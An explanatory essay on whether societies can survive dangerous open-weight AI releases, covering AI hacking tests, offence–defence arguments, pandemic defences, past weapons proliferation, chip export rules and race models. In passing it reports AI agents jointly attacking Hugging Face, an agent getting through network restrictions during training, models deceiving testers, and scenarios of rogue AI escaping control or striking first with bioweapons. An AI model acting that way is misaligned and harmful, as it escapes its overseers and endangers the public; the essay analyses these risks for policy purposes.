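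Downloadable models will soon be better at hacking, too. In December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it built with a US security company and protected much better than its earlier ones. The designers had not planted any route into it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the network's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

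The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network, some of its protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, though their behaviour without them is a fair guide to what an open-weight version would do. The NCSC thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves, but it does not take the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

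Based on AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to six months behind, the NCSC expects similar hacking ability to be downloadable during 2027. In autumn 2026, organisations with strong passwords and few exposed systems were difficult targets for most attackers. Zero Energy was better protected than those organisations, and its designers had not deliberately left a weakness for the models to find.

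## Can defenders make up for a bad release?

Defenders got through the autumn of 2026 by repairing software and closing stolen accounts, often with the help of AI. Supporters of open-weight models had long expected defence to work this way. They argue that a harmful AI will face many well-behaved ones, so the world doesn't need to prevent every bad release.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a 2024 interview with TIME that if someone builds a badly behaved AI, by accident or on purpose, smarter and better-behaved ones will take it down, much as police and armies deal with violent people. He thought that publishing models would speed up progress so much that criminals would always be behind the good side. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open models. LeCun answered that many Americans own very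 powerful weapons. But police can usually cope with an armed civilian because they have more people, more weapons and legal authority. The comparison therefore favours open models only if defenders keep a similar advantage.

LeCun relied on a study by the research institute RAND, which found that the models of the time did not make it easier to plan a biological attack. He allowed that future systems were "a different story". In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he still called the dangers of AI-assisted hacking and bioweapons "very widely overstated", but cited no evidence about newer models.

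More than 200 companies and organisations, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026). The signatories admit that open weights carry real risks, but argue that defenders need advanced models to detect and simulate attacks because attackers already use comparable ones. They add that open models let many teams look for flaws, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

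Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July. He opposed a ban on open-weight models and agreed that they spread economic benefits, but he thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His main worry was biology, where capable models might quickly help people turn viruses into pandemic weapons, while defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions.

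Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while many of the signatories sell chips or cloud computing, or build products on open models. Defenders do need good models, as the letter says, but they can also get them through a closed service, as the participants in Glasswing did. Among defenders, publishing the weights mainly helps those left out of such a programme, but it also helps attackers the programme would have kept out.

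### What favours attackers or defenders

The offence–defence balance describes whether a technology helps attackers more than defenders. The term comes from military studies, where it compares how much each side has to invest to win, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains. Andrew Lohn writes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that it can also refer to the extent of the damage or the difficulty of an operation. These meanings can diverge, since an attack may require little investment and still do little harm.

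Defence is hardest when defenders have to protect every target and an attacker needs only one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes this point about hacking. If a company has 1,000 independent points of entry and secures each with 99.9% reliability, there is still a 63% chance that at least one is open. But an intruder usually has to take many more steps after getting in, and defenders may need to notice only one of them. If each of 50 steps has a 5% chance of giving the intruder away, the chance of staying hidden throughout is only 8%.

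The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that detection matters more than prevention, partly because an attacker has to avoid detection in every request. A model's developer can watch for suspicious requests, but after a release nobody can watch the requests to a downloaded copy. Banks, network operators and laboratory suppliers then have to detect the attacker's work when it reaches them.

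Defenders also need their repairs to reach users quickly. Barak gives the example of MD5, a method of producing short fingerprints of data. Specialists knew of its weaknesses in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. Slow repair does more harm as AI improves, as a simple model shows. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attackers' AI and the defenders' AI each independently find a share *p* of them. If defenders repair every flaw they find, attackers can expect to have 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) usable flaws. If only half of the repairs reach users, attackers can expect 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*/2).

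| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if all repairs reach users | Usable flaws if half do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

Better AI on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later if all repairs reach users, but it helps attackers throughout if only half do. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* similarly warns that any advantage for defence depends on companies investing in it.

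Attacks that spread by themselves are a separate problem, because a computer worm or a contagious disease may take the attacker the same effort whether it reaches a hundred victims or a hundred million. Barak expects the effort needed for very large attacks to rise faster than the damage they do, since killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing as many in a series of small ones. This is plausible for bombs and guns, but it may not hold for attacks that spread.

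It also matters who gets a capability first. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown expect the developers with the most computing power to discover most new capabilities, and suggest that these developers use their lead to protect others from weaker models. Even if progress levels off and followers catch up, the leaders can run more copies of their models. But a developer may not notice a dangerous ability until the model is in wide use. Some abilities may also favour attackers so strongly that a lead helps little. For instance, a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker one.

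### An outbreak against a vaccine

In a pandemic, all of these factors can favour the attacker. Almost everyone may be susceptible, the disease spreads by itself, and protection takes a long time to reach people even if the defenders have the better AI.

Suppose doctors notice an outbreak when 100 people have caught the disease, and the total doubles every five days. After 100 days it has doubled 20 times, to about 100 million people. Real outbreaks slow down as people change their behaviour or become immune, but the example shows how little time there is to respond.

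During the Covid-19 pandemic, the American company Moderna finalised its vaccine design within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. That December, Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the first to have passed a large trial. By the end of 2021, about half of the world's people had completed a first course. This was exceptionally fast, and governments had spent heavily on it. Amodei still uses Operation Warp Speed, the American programme, as his example of why defence takes years.

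An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only a few days, because testing, manufacturing and distribution took nearly all the time. AI may shorten these stages, but somebody still has to make and deliver billions of doses. The G7 governments have backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. In the example, 100 million people would have caught the disease by then, before mass vaccination had begun.

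Some defences work even if no one has identified the pathogen. Good masks and filtered indoor air reduce the spread of most airborne diseases, and laboratories can search waste water for unfamiliar genetic material. If such measures lengthened the doubling time from five days to 20, the outbreak would double only five times in 100 days and reach 3,200 people instead of 100 million. Together they could stop it. If each patient would normally infect three others, and three independent measures each cut transmission by a third, each patient would infect 3 × (2/3)³, or about 0.89 people, and the outbreak would shrink.

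Measures like these allow time for a vaccine, but most of them have to be ready before an outbreak, because no country can refit its schools and offices, or make enough good masks for its nurses and lorry drivers, in the first weeks.

Suppliers and governments may also be able to prevent an attack by controlling dangerous materials and screening DNA orders. These controls work whether an attacker learned the method from an AI, a textbook or a colleague. They would do much less if, as Amodei fears, an attacker needed only widely available materials. So the biological danger of a release depends heavily on whether the necessary materials stay hard to get.

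### An AI acting on its own

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, rejects the idea that good AIs would win because there are more good people. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he argues that an AI may not act on its owner's good intentions. He adds that a minority of rogue systems could defeat a majority by striking first with the weapon that most favours the attacker, and his leading candidate is a biological weapon. In his view, armies have rarely used such weapons mainly because a disease can infect the side that released it, which would not deter an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity.

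Barak is more optimistic because he thinks the harm a misaligned AI can do depends on its power relative to others. He compares it to North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. A country with such weapons might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today North Korea is a poor, isolated state among stronger ones. Barak treats intelligence as roughly proportional to computing power, which people can use for attack, defence or ordinary business. He expects the present order to hold as long as defenders have far more computing power than attackers, although the ratio needed for safety may change. He says a single superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would be fatal, but it would not have to be if it were one of many.

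He therefore rejects Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. He argues that well-behaved superintelligent systems would discover any dangerous technology first, giving people time to prepare. Early discovery helps only if there is some way to prepare. In Bostrom's story of easy nukes, Szilard discovers the danger before anyone else, but this does little to help him.

The open-weight models of 2026 meet Barak's condition fairly well. They are some months behind the best closed models, and their weights don't improve unless somebody retrains them. The largest also need expensive hardware, so one that escaped human control would start with far less computing power than the companies and governments trying to stop it. If a thief stole the best closed model, defenders would no longer have a more capable model, but they would still have more computing power.

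In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Bengio agrees that a large and diverse set of safe AIs "of comparable intelligence" should help against a rogue one. But he most fears that someone could find a better training method that suddenly produces a system far above all the others, leaving defenders with nothing comparable. Barak expects steady, uneven progress without a clear jump. If he is right, defenders will usually have systems close to the strongest one, whereas MIRI assumes a much larger gap when it describes a system that outthinks everyone.

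Defenders also need trustworthy systems that are unlikely to fail at the same time. Suppose each of five defensive systems has a 20% chance of ignoring or joining a rogue AI. If they fail independently, all five fail together about 0.03% of the time. If all five are copies of one model with the same fault, they fail together 20% of the time. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face together in July 2026 resembled the copies. A million AI assistants from a handful of developers may therefore provide much less protection than a million independent systems would.

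### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rely less on using AIs to fight other AIs. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades because people and organisations first have to change how they work.

One proposal is to place the main defences against misuse where an attack reaches its target. A model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender will use it to advertise a product or steal passwords. If developers train the model to refuse, they will either block many honest users or let criminals through. Email filters, browsers that block malicious sites and trained staff give some protection whether a person or a model wrote the message. These defences are well suited to released models because they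 keep working after the developer has lost control.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, which means using measures such as licences, chip export controls and bans on open-weight models to limit how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI. They consider it infeasible because the necessary knowledge is already widespread, training keeps getting cheaper and criminals can ignore licences. Governments would therefore need increasingly harsh restrictions to get the same effect.

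They also think nonproliferation makes society more fragile. If thousands of products depend on the same few models, one flaw can expose them all, as when worms in the 2000s exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows. A society that relies on keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands may also neglect its other defences and suffer badly when somebody leaks the weights. This is a good argument against relying on nonproliferation alone, but a weaker one against using it to gain time, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

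Narayanan and Kapoor regard a catastrophe from misaligned AI as speculative. They argue that a system has to do well in less important work, where dangerous habits would show, before an organisation trusts it with important decisions. They treat deception during testing as an engineering problem that developers can solve. But someone who runs a stolen or downloaded model can skip this trial period and give the model whatever access they like.

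Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the best policy depends on what AI becomes. Early-warning systems and whistleblower protections help in any case. Open model releases spread defensive tools and keep a few companies from gaining too much power, but might make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously pursuing measures like open release while preparing to change course if AI develops differently. But a government that later restricts open releases cannot undo the ones already made.

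Nineteen months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, kept resilience at the centre and called it the most neglected part of the defence against AI risks. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and assume that highly capable models will remain widely available. They also plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and which could produce the kind of jump that Bengio fears. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote. The researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

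Kapoor and colleagues still believe that the pace of human and organisational change limits what AI can do to society, but this pace also limits defenders. In their own example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want researchers to ask how trials could become faster, which would matter a great deal in a pandemic.

### Building defences before they are needed

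Researchers who study how societies could adapt to advanced AI are trying to define resilience more precisely. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) separates resilience from vulnerability, the underlying conditions that make harm more likely. Two countries with the same hospitals and emergency plans could therefore face different dangers if one has more crowded housing. The framework draws on earlier research that links resilience to a society's skills, money, infrastructure and political institutions, and on a 2024 recommendation by Bernardi and colleagues that societies adopt AI-enhanced cyber defence.

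The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups protective measures by what they do before, during and after a shock.

| Purpose | Biological attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Resist: make the shock less likely or less severe | Screen DNA orders and the people who place them | Require a second proof of identity at login; find and repair flaws |
| Absorb: keep essential services going | Detect outbreaks early, trace contacts and quarantine | Isolate infected systems and switch to backups |
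| Recover: restore normal life | Stockpile vaccines, antibiotics and equipment | Rebuild systems from offline copies |
| Adapt: be less vulnerable next time | Strengthen international biosecurity rules | Reward good security and share incident reports |

These examples come from threats that did not involve AI, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against threats that do. Plans for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature. By early 2026, new industry-linked initiatives had announced tens of millions of dollars for resilience, a small sum for a task that could include refitting buildings and stockpiling medicine for whole countries.

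### When a single release is survivable

Bengio's *FAQ* gives a formula that helps show how much defence can achieve. A is the chance that superhuman AI becomes affordable to a mid-sized company within ten years. Given such a system, B is the chance that someone tells it to do something catastrophic, and C is the chance that someone makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is the chance that existing defences then prevent the catastrophe. The overall risk is roughly A × [1 − (1 − B)(1 − C)] × (1 − D).

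If such a system has already been released, A is 1. Suppose B and C are both 50%, which gives a 75% chance of at least one of the two dangers. The risk of catastrophe is then 7.5% if defences work 90% of the time, and 0.75% if they work 99% of the time. Better defences can therefore reduce the risk as much as a large cut in the number of people with access, which is a strong argument for investing in defence.

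But D has to cover everything people ever do with the weights, and even very reliable defences will probably fail eventually if there are enough attacks. That is tolerable only if society can recover from the first failure.

Society can survive a single release if no early attack can disable the defenders and they can respond faster than the harm grows. Most hacking meets both conditions, provided that hospitals, power companies and other essential services can isolate damaged systems and restore them from backups.

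A release that made pandemic weapons much easier to build would be survivable if suppliers could still block access to the necessary materials, or if countries already had protections that slow any airborne disease. Without either defence, a vaccine would probably come too late for many millions of people, even if civilisation survived.

A rogue AI is survivable if defenders have systems at least as capable, much more computing power, and good reason to believe that their systems don't share its faults. They would have to keep these advantages for as long as anyone could run the released model. That would be easiest if the model were well behind the frontier and stayed there. Defenders would be in the worst position if the first system to be released or escape were far ahead of all the others.

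## How well have other dangerous technologies been contained?

When no defence against a dangerous technology is ready, people have to keep it from spreading. Governments and police have tried to do this with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons for decades. They have failed repeatedly, but no failure has destroyed civilisation. The reasons civilisation survived matter more than the number of failures, because some of those reasons may not apply to AI.

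### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy replied that "unless we are successful" there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). There were probably six in 1970, counting Israel, which has never declared its weapons. India tested a device in 1974. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts nine nuclear-armed states in January 2026, with about 12,187 warheads between them.

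Kennedy's forecast described what might happen if diplomacy failed, so it is a poor example of exaggerated fear. Governments then worked hard at diplomacy, agreeing a partial test ban that summer and opening the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to build them, and in return they get help with civilian nuclear power. Nobody knows how many countries would have built bombs without the treaty, though some would surely have decided against it because a bomb was too expensive or would make them a target.

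The scarcity of fissile material did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Physicists in many countries understood the principle of the bomb by the 1950s, but they could not get plutonium or highly enriched uranium without large plants and specialised equipment that few firms made. A government that wanted a bomb usually needed years to build these plants, which gave others time to notice and object.

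Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check a country's records against what they measure at its nuclear plants, which works only at sites they can visit. Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but ran a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected sites, and outsiders learned its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. In North Korea, inspectors noticed in 1992 that the government's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. North Korea refused them further access, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had found the breach 14 years before the test, but no government was willing to risk a war by using force to stop the programme.

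Security guarantees made countries less eager to have a bomb. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build one but relied on American protection. South Korea started a secret programme in the 1970s and dropped it under pressure from the United States, whose troops it needed. But countries can break such promises. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for security assurances from Russia and others, and Russia later invaded.

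Since Kennedy spoke, six more countries have built nuclear weapons, and South Africa has dismantled its arsenal. Only North Korea built its bomb after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, while China and South Africa joined after building theirs. The new arsenals have not led to a nuclear war, partly because every nuclear-armed government expects retaliation if it attacks another.

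The worst known leak of nuclear weapons technology came from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a contractor to a European enrichment company. He took designs home, and they helped Pakistan build its bomb. From the late 1980s he and a network of businessmen sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. In October 2003 Western governments had a ship carrying parts to Libya diverted and searched. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in 2004 and received a pardon, but spent about five years under house arrest.

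Investigators later found digital copies of bomb designs on the network's computers and could not be sure who else had them. This is the closest nuclear parallel to a leaked AI model. But the buyers still had to make the fissile material. Libya never got an enrichment plant working, Iran was not among the nine nuclear-armed states in 2026, and North Korea used plutonium from its own reactor in its first test.

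### A treaty without inspection

In April 1972, governments signed a treaty banning biological weapons. Britain's draft had included inspections and a ban on weapons research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty.

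The Soviet biological weapons programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities. Some belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation set up as a civilian cover. Within a year of an order to prepare for war, the plants could have started producing thousands of tonnes of agents. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the plant and could not prove it.

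The decisive evidence came from the director of a major Soviet facility, who defected to Britain in October 1989, nearly 18 years after the expansion began. American and British leaders and officials then pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied it existed, although Soviet documents show he knew about it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but left the officials who ran it in their posts. Russia agreed that year to open its military laboratories to visitors, then stalled the talks until they ended in 1996. Leitenberg reports that three of these laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, so nobody abroad could tell whether the work had stopped.

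Without inspection, an honest government also has difficulty proving its innocence. The United States announced the end of its own programme in November 1969. For more than a year afterwards, American agencies used a double agent to tell the Soviets, falsely, that it was continuing in secret. Leitenberg doubts that this influenced the Soviet decision. But if the Soviet leaders had believed the story, the Americans would have had no agreed way to disprove it.

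Iraq and South Africa had also signed the treaty, and both worked on biological weapons in the 1980s. The Soviet breach was much larger, but it still did not lead to a catastrophe. The Soviet Union wanted to survive, so it had strong reasons not to start a biological war with a nuclear power. It also kept its weapons under state control. Leitenberg finds that virtually nothing spread from the programme to other countries, and Western aid later helped convert many of its facilities to civilian work. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* describes a remaining worry that other countries could recruit former Soviet weapons scientists.

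### Aum Shinrikyo

Fear of retaliation does not restrain a group that wants the world to end. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to hasten the apocalypse, is the best-documented example. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row, for the second edition of their study, *オウム真理教* (2012).

In 1990 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released what it hoped was a deadly toxin in and around Tokyo 20 to 40 times. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice. In 1993 it tried anthrax, but it had only a harmless strain of the kind vets use in vaccines. Neighbours complained of a foul smell. Bleek notes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995.

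The biological work failed for several reasons. Bleek argues that even with a dangerous strain, the cult would have struggled to grow it, spread it and avoid infecting its own members. Danzig and his co-authors compare growing bacteria to playing a sport or speaking a foreign language, which nobody learns from books alone. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, added to these problems by giving money and authority to people poorly placed to judge the work. He also confined most of the programme to a small inner circle to keep it secret, which cut it off from outside expertise.

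The cult had more success with chemical weapons. In June 1994 it released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring about 200. Local police found weedkiller in the home of one of the victims and focused their investigation on him. That November, police found traces of sarin production in the soil beside the cult's compound, but Japan had no law against making poison gas. Police eventually linked a cult member to a kidnapping and planned a raid for 22 March 1995. The cult found out and attacked the subway on 20 March. Thirteen people died, and about 6,000 went to hospital.

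By the time of the subway attack, the police had been missing signs for more than five years. In November 1989, Aum members had murdered a lawyer who was investigating the cult, along with his wife and baby son, and had left an Aum badge in the family's home. After the attack, the authorities put thousands of officers on the case. Evidence that had been available all along soon pointed to Aum, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001).

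Even this poor policing did some good. In October 1990 officers arrested three of the cult's leaders over an illegal land purchase. The officers knew nothing of the weapons, but the cult expected a raid, dismantled its facilities and did not restart its biological work until 1992. In January 1995, after newspapers reported the traces in the soil, the cult disposed of its stock of sarin. It therefore had to make a new batch for the subway attack in about two days, and that batch was much weaker than the sarin it had used in Matsumoto. Danzig and colleagues conclude that police pressure may not deter such a group but can seriously disrupt its work.

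The attack also led to some bad forecasts. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, but no terrorist has caused mass deaths with a biological or nuclear weapon.

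### What made control work

Five conditions explain most of the successes: a physical bottleneck, activity that outsiders can see, few capable actors, slow copying, and limited harm when someone evades the controls. The table scores the weapons, the training of a frontier model, and published model weights on each condition.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Soviet biological programme | Aum Shinrikyo | Training a frontier model | Published weights |
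|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Strong: plutonium or enriched uranium | Weak: equipment with civilian uses | Partial: dangerous strains and practical skill | Partial: large numbers of advanced chips | Weak: only the hardware to run the model |
| Visible activity | Mostly: large plants and detectable tests | Poor: civilian cover and closed sites | Good: smells, complaints and crimes | Partial: large data centres, but not what runs in them | None once people have downloaded the file |
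| Few capable actors | Yes: mostly states with advanced industry | Yes: a superpower | Yes: few groups had such money and staff | Yes for now, but costs keep falling | No: anyone with suitable hardware |
| Slow copying | Yes: years | Yes: staff and plants were hard to move | Yes: each new agent meant starting again | Partial: followers need months | No: hours |
| Bounded harm | So far, through deterrence | So far, for the same reason | Yes: the weapons mostly failed | Depends on the model and who controls it | Depends on the model and the defences |

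No weapon in the table fully meets every condition. Biological weapons had a weak bottleneck, but a state kept control of them. The police overlooked much visible activity at Aum, but the cult's incompetence limited the harm. One condition can therefore make up for another, but a technology becomes very hard to control when most of the conditions fail together.

Training a frontier model, like making bomb material, still takes scarce equipment, a lot of electricity and skilled staff, so governments can identify most of the organisations able to do it. They already restrict exports of advanced chips. But a bomb needs roughly as much plutonium or uranium as it did decades ago, while Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to match a given model falls about sixfold a year. A nuclear-style limit on training would therefore have to cover more organisations each year. Inspectors would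 also find a data centre harder to judge than an enrichment plant, because the same chips can be used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions.

Published model weights differ from all of these weapons in how easily they can be copied. A thief who steals a bomb has only one, and its owner can tell it is missing, whereas someone who copies a file leaves the original in place and can pass on a thousand more copies. Each new nuclear power had to make or acquire its own fissile material, but anyone with the weights can use the model without repeating the training run.

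### How far the comparison holds

A file of weights does nothing without chips, so an optimist could compare it to Khan's drawings rather than to a bomb. Aum's failures suggest that information is no substitute for practice, but this applies more to biology than to hacking, where the model can do most of the work itself. Chips are also much easier to get than bomb material, since a criminal can rent them by the hour, which Libya could not do with an enrichment plant.

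Optimists can also point out that fairly careless enforcement achieved a lot. Arrests over a land deal interrupted Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme, which the police did not know existed. This worked because Aum could lose its facilities and would need a long time to replace them. By contrast, a group that deleted its copy of a published AI model before a raid could download it again the next day.

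The larger difference is how much time enforcers have to act. The Soviet programme expanded for nearly 18 years before a defector exposed it, and Aum committed crimes for more than five years before the police moved against it. These delays were survivable because the weapons took years to develop and spread little or not at all. In AISI's tests, open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. If enforcers were as slow as the police were with Aum, several generations of models would appear before they acted.

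The table can also be read too pessimistically. It compares a published file with whole weapons programmes, but most files are harmless. The failed conditions matter only for a model that can cause extreme harm, and nobody has shown that any model published so far can. The forecasts that followed Aum's attack also show the risk of treating a frightening possibility as imminent.

### A record that only survivors can write

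History may look safer than it was, because no historian would be left to record a leaked technology that had destroyed civilisation. The record therefore cannot contain what Bostrom calls a black ball. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom named this kind of blind spot the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper.

Suppose the yearly chance that nuclear weapons would end civilisation was either 0.1% or 2%, and both seemed equally likely in 1945. The chance of surviving 80 years is about 92% at the lower rate and 20% at the higher one. On the ordinary view, survival raises the probability of the lower rate from 50% to about 82%. The opposing view is that survival is not evidence for either rate, because people could not have observed anything else.

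Past survival is probably some evidence of safety, as a story by the philosopher John Leslie illustrates. If fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss, he has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death. But surviving one technology cannot show that a different one is safe, and the sample is small. The 11 known failures of control are six new nuclear powers, the Khan network, three secret biological programmes and Aum. If each had carried a 10% chance of ending civilisation, people would still have had a 31% chance of surviving them all. Even if the failures were alike and independent, surviving all 11 would show with 95% confidence only that each had less than about a 24% chance of ending civilisation.

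The count leaves out undiscovered breaches, since a secret programme with no defectors or accidents would look the same as compliance.

Smaller failures are better evidence because people survive to report them. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. Such incidents make nuclear peace look more fragile than a count of wars would. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is similarly useful because outside investigators could study the records. Soviet officials hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk deaths for years, and an AI company could also hide an accident unless outsiders had the right to investigate.

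## Which rules could stop a dangerous release, and where do they fail?

Rules have to apply before a dangerous release, because an investigation afterwards would come too late. They can apply at any stage from the sale of chips onwards. Regulating chip sales means watching only a few companies, but at that stage nobody knows what the finished model will be able to do. By the time testers have measured a model's abilities, its weights already exist, and someone can publish or steal them.

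### Chips and data centres

Advanced chips are the main chokepoint because every frontier developer needs them and few companies make them. The US Commerce Department restricts their export to China, but Chinese companies could apparently rent time on the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of the chips because data centres there served customers in China.

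A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this rental. Anyone who sells advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if they know it provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or 21 other countries under arms embargoes. The limit is equivalent to about 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Sellers must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers and their ownership, and if the data centre refuses, that counts as a sign that the seller knew. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can need authorisation if the data centre starts serving restricted customers.

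The limit makes large training runs slow. It allows about 7.5 × 10^17 calculations a second at 16-bit precision. A training run using 40% of that would perform about 2.6 × 10^22 calculations a day. The largest Chinese runs used roughly 2 × 10^25 calculations, according to Epoch AI estimates in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Repeating one under the limit would take a little over two years. If the computing needed for the same result falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a developer starting a year later could get that result in about four months. The limit would have to keep falling to have the same effect.

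Sellers can check contracts and ownership, but they can't see what a customer runs on the chips. The export rule also doesn't cover chips in American data centres, because they haven't been exported. Developers can avoid it by smuggling chips or using Chinese-made ones. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* to make smuggling harder by tracking inventories and having chips report their location.

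These rules do little about models that are already public. Kimi K3 runs on eight GB300 chips, and a data centre could rent out 27 such sets to Chinese companies without reaching the limit. An article in Just Security concludes that export controls may gain time but cannot determine who leads in AI.

### Training

Governments often use the amount of computing in a training run as a warning sign, because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. A 2023 US executive order, a January 2025 export rule and California's law on frontier AI all used a threshold of 10^26 operations.

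The threshold is already a poor guide to danger. ChinaTalk reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 was thought to have reached it, so it would have missed both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year were also below it, including some that advanced the frontier.

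In practice, developers police their own training. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It later stopped another run after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions, and paused similar work. Developers that monitor their training can catch problems early, but no inspector checks those that don't monitor it or don't want to stop.

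### Why competitors cut corners

A team that stops a training run gives its rivals time to get ahead. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

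A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses precaution level *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − 0.2, which is also the chance that its AI is safe. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*) × *s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore raise *s* to 0.2/*e* without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. If *e* is 1, that limit is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* is 0.5, the limit is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. With *e* at 0.5, a lead of 0.5 would allow full precautions.

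The more teams there are, the less likely it is that one has a comfortable lead. The table gives the average chance of disaster if each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Number of teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 67% | 42% |
| Five | 83% | 67% |

These percentages depend on invented units and are not forecasts. The model also assumes a single winner, whereas real developers keep overtaking one another. But companies that compete for customers and investors still face a similar pressure.

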